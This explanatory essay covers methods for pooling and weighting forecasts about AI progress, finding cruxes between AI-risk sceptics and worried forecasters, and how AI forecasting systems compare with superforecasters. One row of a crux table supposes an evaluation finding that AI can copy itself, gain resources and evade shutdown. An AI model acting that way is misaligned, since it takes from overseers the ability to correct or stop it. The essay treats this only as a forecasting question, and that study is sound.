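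combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

Suppose two forecasters both started at 5%. One then saw evidence that moved her to 10%, and the other saw unrelated evidence that moved him to 60%. The combined odds are 0.111 × 1.5 × 19 = 3.17, or a probability of 76%. This is higher than either forecast because both pieces of evidence raised the probability. This calculation could apply when one forecaster has seen unpublished results inside an AI company, but most public disagreements about AI concern evidence that everyone has seen.

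The disagreement is usually about which model of AI progress is right, so linear pooling is the better default. Tammet and colleagues also cite tournament studies in which forecasts became more accurate when researchers pushed the average log-odds further from zero. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would lower the 16% forecast to 7.5%. That correction is useful when each forecaster has different evidence, but here it would mostly erase the minority view.

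Pooling also goes wrong when forecasters have deferred to one another. Suppose Adam's own view is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing from Adam, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. So Lewis advises people to publish the probability they would give "by my lights" and keep it separate from the one they hold after considering everyone else's. A minority forecaster can then argue for 60% in public while using a lower number for her own decisions.

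### Letting results change the weights

The reader's initial weight of 0.2 is a guess, but she can correct it with Bayes' rule once the event has or hasn't happened:

new weight = old weight × probability the forecaster gave to what happened / probability the linear pool gave to it

If the event happens, the minority's weight rises to 0.2 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.6. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.2 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.1. If both forecasters repeat their probabilities for a similar event the next year, the pooled forecast will be 40% if the first event happened and 15% if it didn't.

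The XPT shows how much the weights can depend on what counts as a separate result. Suppose someone had started with a weight of 0.2 on the domain experts and 0.8 on the superforecasters. Treating the four AI questions as independent would raise the experts' weight to 94%. Treating them as one result, to which the experts gave about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, would raise it to just under 40%, which is more defensible.

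This way of updating has a guarantee. Over any sequence of questions, the linear pool gives the whole sequence of results a probability equal to the weighted average of the probabilities the forecasters gave it. The pool's probability is therefore at least w times that of any forecaster who started with weight w. Taking negative logarithms gives:

pool's total log penalty ≤ forecaster's total log penalty + ln(1/w)

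With an initial weight of 0.2, the pool can never end more than ln 5, or 1.6, behind the minority forecaster, however many questions there are. It can't end more than ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, behind the consensus. Here are the total penalties for five yearly questions on which the consensus always says 10% and the minority always says 60%:

| Forecast | None of the five events happens | Three of the five happen |
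|---|---|---|
| Consensus alone | 0.53 | 7.12 |
| Minority alone | 4.58 | 3.37 |
| Pool, starting at 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.75 | 4.88 |

Including the minority view adds 0.22 to the reader's loss if the consensus is right, but reduces her loss by 2.24 if three events happen. Giving a serious minority view a small early weight therefore risks little. With a weight of 5%, she can lose at most 0.05 relative to the consensus and 3.0 relative to the minority. If she gives the minority no weight, no number of successes will ever raise that weight, and her loss relative to the minority has no limit.

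She can't give every minority view this much weight, because the weights have to add up to 1. If she divides 20% equally among ten minority views, each gets 2% and the bound for each becomes 3.9. So it matters to check which views are serious before giving them any weight.

The guarantee also requires results to arrive one at a time, so that she can update between them. Suppose three questions all close on 31 December and all three events happen. Her pool gave each a 20% chance, so its total penalty is 4.8, compared with 1.5 for the minority. The gap of 3.3 is twice the maximum that the guarantee is supposed to allow. Many AI questions close at the end of the year, so she should include some that close earlier. The proof also doesn't work for logarithmic pooling, even though *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes that as the pooling method that corresponds to the log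 score.

Finally, the guarantee only compares her with the forecasters in the pool. If all of them are bad, she can follow the best one closely and still forecast badly.

### When the best forecaster changes

The ordinary update assumes that the same forecaster is best throughout. But in AI, someone who expected slow growth might have been right until 2023 and wrong afterwards. In the example, the minority's weight falls from 20% to below 0.01% after ten years in which the event never happens. If the event then starts happening every year, the minority doesn't outweigh the consensus until the sixth year.

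Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced a remedy, called fixed share, in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). After each update, every forecaster gives a small fraction α of her weight to the others. With two forecasters:

weight for the next question = (1 − α) × own updated weight + α × the other's updated weight

If fixed share uses an α of 5%, the minority's weight settles at about 9% during the ten quiet years, and two successes are then enough to make it larger than the consensus's. If the best forecaster never changes, fixed share with this α adds only a little to the total penalty over 20 questions, at most about 1.0.

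Suppose instead that the consensus is best for the first ten questions, when none of the events happen, and the minority is best for the next ten, when all of them do. The ordinary pool ends 9.7 behind someone who switched from the consensus to the minority after the tenth question, and fixed share ends at most 4.1 behind.

A value of 5% means expecting the best forecaster to change about once in 20 questions. Someone who thinks new training methods often overturn old trends should choose a higher value.

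### Cooke's performance weights

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described his method for testing experts before using their forecasts. Analysts have used it for risks such as nuclear plant accidents and volcanic eruptions. They ask each expert for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile on every question of interest. They also ask around ten or more calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts know or will soon learn.

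The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which for a calibrated expert should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert's results would differ from those percentages at least as much as the observed results do. He multiplies it by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow intervals, to get each expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the method combines the remaining experts' distributions in a linear pool.

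With ten calibration questions, the accuracy score falls very quickly:

| Answers in the four ranges, from lowest to highest | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0.0006 |

An expert gets almost no weight if five of the true answers fall above her 95th percentile, however narrow her intervals are. A minority expert with good intervals could outweigh the rest of the panel.

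Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. The result therefore depends partly on how much credit the score, which Cooke designed, gives to informativeness.

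AI forecasters could use the method now for next year's benchmark results. But its accuracy score assumes that the results are independent of one another, and a single jump in language model capabilities could push half of them above an expert's 95th percentile. The analyst might then give nearly all the weight to whoever happened to expect that jump.

Calibration questions should test the same skill as the questions of interest, which is harder to arrange for AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so nobody knows which short-run questions would identify a good forecaster of AGI.

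### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that needs no past record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to say yes. Suppose 65% say yes and the average prediction is that 77% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes when people expected 23%, so the method chooses "no", the correct answer, even though most people said yes.

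The "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. It works because people who are unsure whether an answer is true predict a vote share between what they would expect if it were true and what they would expect if it were false. The true answer gets the share expected if it is true, which is higher than the average prediction. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnoses and artwork prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

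Most of those questions already had answers that some participants could know. The evidence that the method works for predicting future events is weaker. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried it on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US elections in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). It did slightly better than other ways of combining answers, but only with people whose expertise they had tested.

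Nobody yet knows how AI will progress, though some people may understand the evidence better than others. Publicity may also influence people's predictions of one another's answers. Suppose 20% of researchers expect AGI by 2030, but headlines lead the group to think that 30% do. The method would then reject the minority's answer whether or not AGI was near.

The LEAP panel came close to collecting the necessary data when it asked members to predict how their colleagues would vote at the end of 2030. The method needs each member's own answer and their prediction of what colleagues would answer now. A panel could easily add both questions. Forecasters could reasonably treat the result as one more forecast in the pool, with a modest weight until the method has a record on AI.

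### Acting on a view that is probably wrong

A person can think that a minority view is probably wrong and still have good reason to prepare for it. Suppose preparing costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event happens. Preparing is worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than C, which gives the cost-loss rule:

prepare if p > C / L

A researcher is deciding whether to spend a tenth of her time next year preparing for AI agents that can carry out whole studies in her field. The consensus forecast is a 10% chance that such agents will arrive, and the minority forecast is 60%. She gives the minority forecast a weight of 0.1, so her own forecast is 15%.

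Preparing would take a tenth of a year, or 1.2 months of work. If the agents arrive and she isn't prepared, she expects to lose ten months on a project that they make obsolete, which preparing would avoid. She should therefore prepare if she thinks the probability that they arrive is above 1.2/10, or 12%. The consensus forecast alone is below that threshold, but any weight above 4% on the minority view puts her forecast above it. She should prepare whether her forecast is 15% or 20%.

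L includes only the loss that preparing would avoid. If preparation had a 50% chance of working, she would expect it to avoid a loss of five months, and her threshold would rise to 24%. At a probability of 15%, she breaks even if preparing avoids a loss of eight months.

She should also decide on each further tenth of her time separately. If a second tenth would avoid only another four months' loss, its threshold would be 30%, so a 15% chance would justify the first tenth but not the second.

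Waiting may be better still if an informative result is due soon. Suppose that result has a 25% chance of raising her probability to 40% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 6.7%. Preparing now gains her 0.15 × 10 − 1.2 = 0.3 months on average. If she waits, she will prepare only if the probability rises, and preparing will then avoid seven months' loss instead of ten. That gains her 0.25 × (0.4 × 7 − 1.2) = 0.4 months on average, so she should wait. If late preparation would avoid only five months' loss, waiting gains her 0.2 months, and she should start now.

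## Finding the evidence that would settle a disagreement

The researcher who decided to wait knew which result she was waiting for and how much it would change her mind. People who disagree about the overall future of AI rarely know what evidence would change their minds, or by how much. One expects AI to transform the world within ten years, another expects a useful but ordinary technology, and they can argue for months without naming anything they predict differently for next year.

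A crux is a question whose answer would bring two people who disagree about a distant event closer together. To find one, they can work backwards from the event. They ask what would have to happen first if one of them were right, and attach a date and a threshold that anyone can check. Each then says how likely a "yes" is, and what they would believe about the event after a "yes" and after a "no".

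### How much a crux is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives some distant event a 20% chance. She thinks a nearer question has a 25% chance of resolving "yes", which would move her to 50%, while a "no" would move her to 10%. Her average forecast after the answer is:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

It stays at 20%, as it must if she is consistent. The expected size of the change is not zero, though:

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 percentage points

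Percentage points are a poor measure for small probabilities, because a move from 0.1% to 1% hardly counts although it is tenfold. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore use a logarithmic measure, which they call the value of information. It is the amount by which the answer should reduce the forecaster's log penalty on the distant event. With a probability of p, the penalty she expects is:

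H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At a forecast of 20%, her expected penalty is 0.50. Once she knows the answer to the nearer question, the penalty will average 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.75 × 0.33, or about 0.42. The crux removes 17% of her expected penalty, so it is 17% as informative as learning whether the distant event will happen.

A dramatic result can have almost no value on this measure if it is unlikely enough. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would have raised their estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave this only about a 0.2% chance. Such "red flags" are worth writing down, but waiting for one is unlikely to teach us much.

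A question that would teach two people a lot may still not bring them closer together. A good crux is a question where they disagree about how likely each outcome is but would draw the same conclusion from whichever one occurs. In an example from the study, Alice gives human extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030, and Bob thinks there is a 44% chance. Both would put the risk of extinction at 90% if that growth happens and under 1% if it doesn't, so they will agree in 2030 either way.

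### What 22 people found in eight weeks

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would move one side towards the other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended most of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

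They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median answers for five questions that resolve by 2030:

| Question | Worried: chance of "yes" | Worried: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
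| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

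(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average exactly to the groups' overall forecasts.)

The first question was among the best for closing the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to reduce the difference between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups disagreed strongly about how likely the finding was, as Alice and Bob did about growth, but they also disagreed about what it would mean. After a "yes", the median sceptic would still be at 1% and the median worried participant at 25%.

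Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention to superforecasters and ignore the safety researchers. This may be deference, but the study considers it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, it is an awkward crux because it leaves open what would change those people's minds in the first place.

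Several popular subjects of argument turned out to be nearly useless for settling the disagreement. Faster economic growth would not change the median participant's forecast in either group. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the worried group would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% instead of 24%, and the sceptics would put it at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The next impressive result probably won't end the argument about catastrophe.

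By the end of the project, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even that fall was due in good part to the news. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

The obvious explanation is that they hadn't understood each other, and the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year earlier hadn't ruled this out. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants in the tournament changed their minds in months of debate, even among the most active, and even though they could earn money for persuading others. Participants offered their own explanations. One doubted that written comments could persuade people. Another often waited more than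 a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Others mentioned the number of dropouts and the stubbornness that comes with being on a team.

The 2023 study dealt with most of these complaints. It was small, and opponents met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. They could summarise each other's best arguments well but still didn't converge, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the cause of their disagreement. The researchers conclude it is unclear how much people's views on AI risk depend on explicit arguments, and how much on world views that are hard to put into words or on motives unrelated to the truth.

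Some of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would exist by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group 40%. A question that resolves in 2030 can't test much of a disagreement about the centuries after 2100.

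The two groups also started from different base rates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No single result shows which comparison is right.

Fast agreement is also unlikely, because moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The METR finding would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about ten. Two independent findings of that strength would raise her estimate to 11%, and a third would raise it above the worried group's. But she thinks even the METR finding has only a 1% chance of happening.

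The study's limits may make its cruxes look a little weaker than they are. The organisers did not ask participants how they would react to several surprises together. Participants had about ten minutes for most questions, and the organisers calculated their forecasts after a "no" instead of asking for them. The two sides may also have pictured different events. If the question is whether an AI will evade shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a "yes" to mean a machine resisting a government, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory demonstration that only technically counts. A more detailed question would remove some of that difference.

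In *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a critic considers this the best attempt of its kind but still can't use the cruxes to improve a model of the world. The complaint is fair, because the cruxes are a list of probabilities with few reasons attached. Collaborations of this kind seldom produce a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), based on 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem. That finding is probably too optimistic, since all 29 had completed their projects.

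### Writing the update down first

Even when two people can't agree, each can decide in advance what would count against their own view. A forecaster should record the question, the deadline and four numbers: her present forecast for the distant event, her probability of a "yes", and the forecasts she would move to after a "yes" and after a "no". Any three of these numbers determine the fourth:

forecast after "no" = (forecast now − chance of "yes" × forecast after "yes") / chance of "no"

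In the first example, this gives (20% − 0.25 × 50%) / 0.75 = 10%. If she claimed instead that a "yes" would move her to 90%, the formula would give −3%, which is impossible. Either she would not move that far, or a "yes" is less likely than she says, or 20% is too low. It is much better to find this inconsistency before the result is known.

A reader who is trying to choose between a minority view and the consensus needs questions on which the two give very different probabilities. Here are three, with the share of her uncertainty that each answer should remove if she starts with equal weight on both views:

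| Minority says | Consensus says | "Yes" favours minority by | "No" favours consensus by | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 21% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 2% |

A "yes" to the last question would be the strongest evidence for the minority, but she should expect one only about once in 36 cases. The first question is more than ten times as useful to her.

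She should also choose indicators of different kinds. One new model can raise five benchmark scores on the same day, and a developer can train for all five. Spending figures, outside assessments and data from inside companies have their own faults, but they are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

### A table for the dispute about AI-led research

The accounts from METR, Naam and Google left it unclear how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI systems doing AI research will make progress faster still in the year to October 2027. She could build her table from figures and forecasts published in 2026:

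| Indicator, by October 2027 | Published in 2026 | Counts as "yes" | Chance of "yes" if claim is true / false | Her 50% becomes, after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | Rising 14 points a year | Gain of over 20 points in a year | 55% / 10% | 85% / 33% |
| 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | 16 minutes, growing slowly | Over 1 hour | 60% / 20% | 75% / 33% |
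| METR's next assessment of Anthropic | Progress 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | METR finds a further speed-up | 50% / 10% | 83% / 36% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP medians for 8 hours: 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | 8 hours reached | 85% / 75% | 53% / 38% |
| AI systems against Metaculus's professional forecasters | Metaculus projects that AI will pass them by mid-2027 | AI is ahead | 75% / 60% | 56% / 38% |

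The chances in the fourth column are invented, and readers who disagree can substitute their own, but there are reasons for the thresholds. One hour is between two projections for October 2027. If the internal horizon at OpenAI keeps doubling about every 19 months, it will be only 25 minutes by then, but at the benchmarks' pace it would be nearly two hours.

The time horizon in the fourth row is a good test of whether the LEAP panel is too cautious, but not of this claim, because horizons will probably pass eight hours soon even if AI speeds up research no further. The last row has the same weakness. Forecasters often choose questions like these because somebody has already published a prediction, but a question can help settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different answers.

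Results in the strong rows could have other explanations. A surge in spending could raise Epoch AI's index by 20 points without any help from AI researchers, so she should also write down how much spending growth she expects. OpenAI could change which tasks it counts. METR may not get the same access to Anthropic again, so she should decide now that a missing assessment will not count as a "no". If two rows resolve "yes" because of one new model, she shouldn't apply both updates in full.

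Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, so it is a useful addition to the table. But it also falls when a company spends more on training, so a faster fall would be ambiguous in the same way as a jump in the index.

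### AI systems as a cheap further opinion

A forecaster filling in such a table can now ask an AI system for forecasts. These systems use language models to search for news and data, produce several estimates and combine them. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

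AI systems forecast well in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters on questions about data series and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it.

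Forecasters had expected this to take longer. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many respondents added that an early win wouldn't mean much. Parity is also not quite the same as beating the baseline. In February, Metaculus (2026) extended the trend on its own benchmark and projected that AI would pass its community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

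*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that the machines have caught up. It objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are part of their method. ForecastBench has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. The institute admits that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

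Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices and found that none beat them, after allowing for the number of tests. That supports Good Judgment's view of the AI systems, but the superforecasters' median didn't beat the prices either.

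Good Judgment's evidence that its forecasters add something comes mainly from US interest rate decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s. They were right, but this improves the log score by only 0.08 over a forecast of 92%, and one wrong forecast at 100% would bring an infinite penalty. Good Judgment's objections to the benchmark are stronger than this defence of its forecasters.

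The Metaculus Cup is a live contest, so it avoids the problem of the old baseline. But its questions run for about four months at most, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition results. Overall, the evidence shows that the best systems are close to skilled people on short-term questions, but it doesn't settle whether the systems or the people are ahead.

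Working with cruxes requires forecasting one event on the assumption that another has happened, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A user can check a system by asking separately for all four numbers in the formula above. If the numbers are inconsistent, the system's estimate of a crux's value is unreliable.

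A conditional forecast is also different from a forecast of the condition's effect. Catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments pass strict AI laws by 2030, because frightening AI systems would have led to the laws. To measure how well AI systems distinguish these two kinds of forecast, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

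No published test shows that AI systems forecast AI progress well, and the available evidence suggests they don't. Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced a solution, which has not yet been formally validated. One such miss is weak evidence, but the AI systems start from base rates much as superforecasters do, and may be making the same mistake for the same reason. The institute's experts say that telling the systems to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't help, because they then raise every estimate without working out what would follow.

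Agreement among several AI systems is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters, because the systems use similar language models and draw on the same market prices. Their short-term forecasts can still help with questions such as how much companies will spend next year. Before their forecasts of AI progress can be used the same way, somebody has to build a record of how accurate they are. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has a convenient format for this. It lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, gives the systems' reasons, and notes which questions have resolved. A forecaster could do the same for each row of her indicator table for a few dollars, and by October 2027 she would have results to judge the AI systems by.
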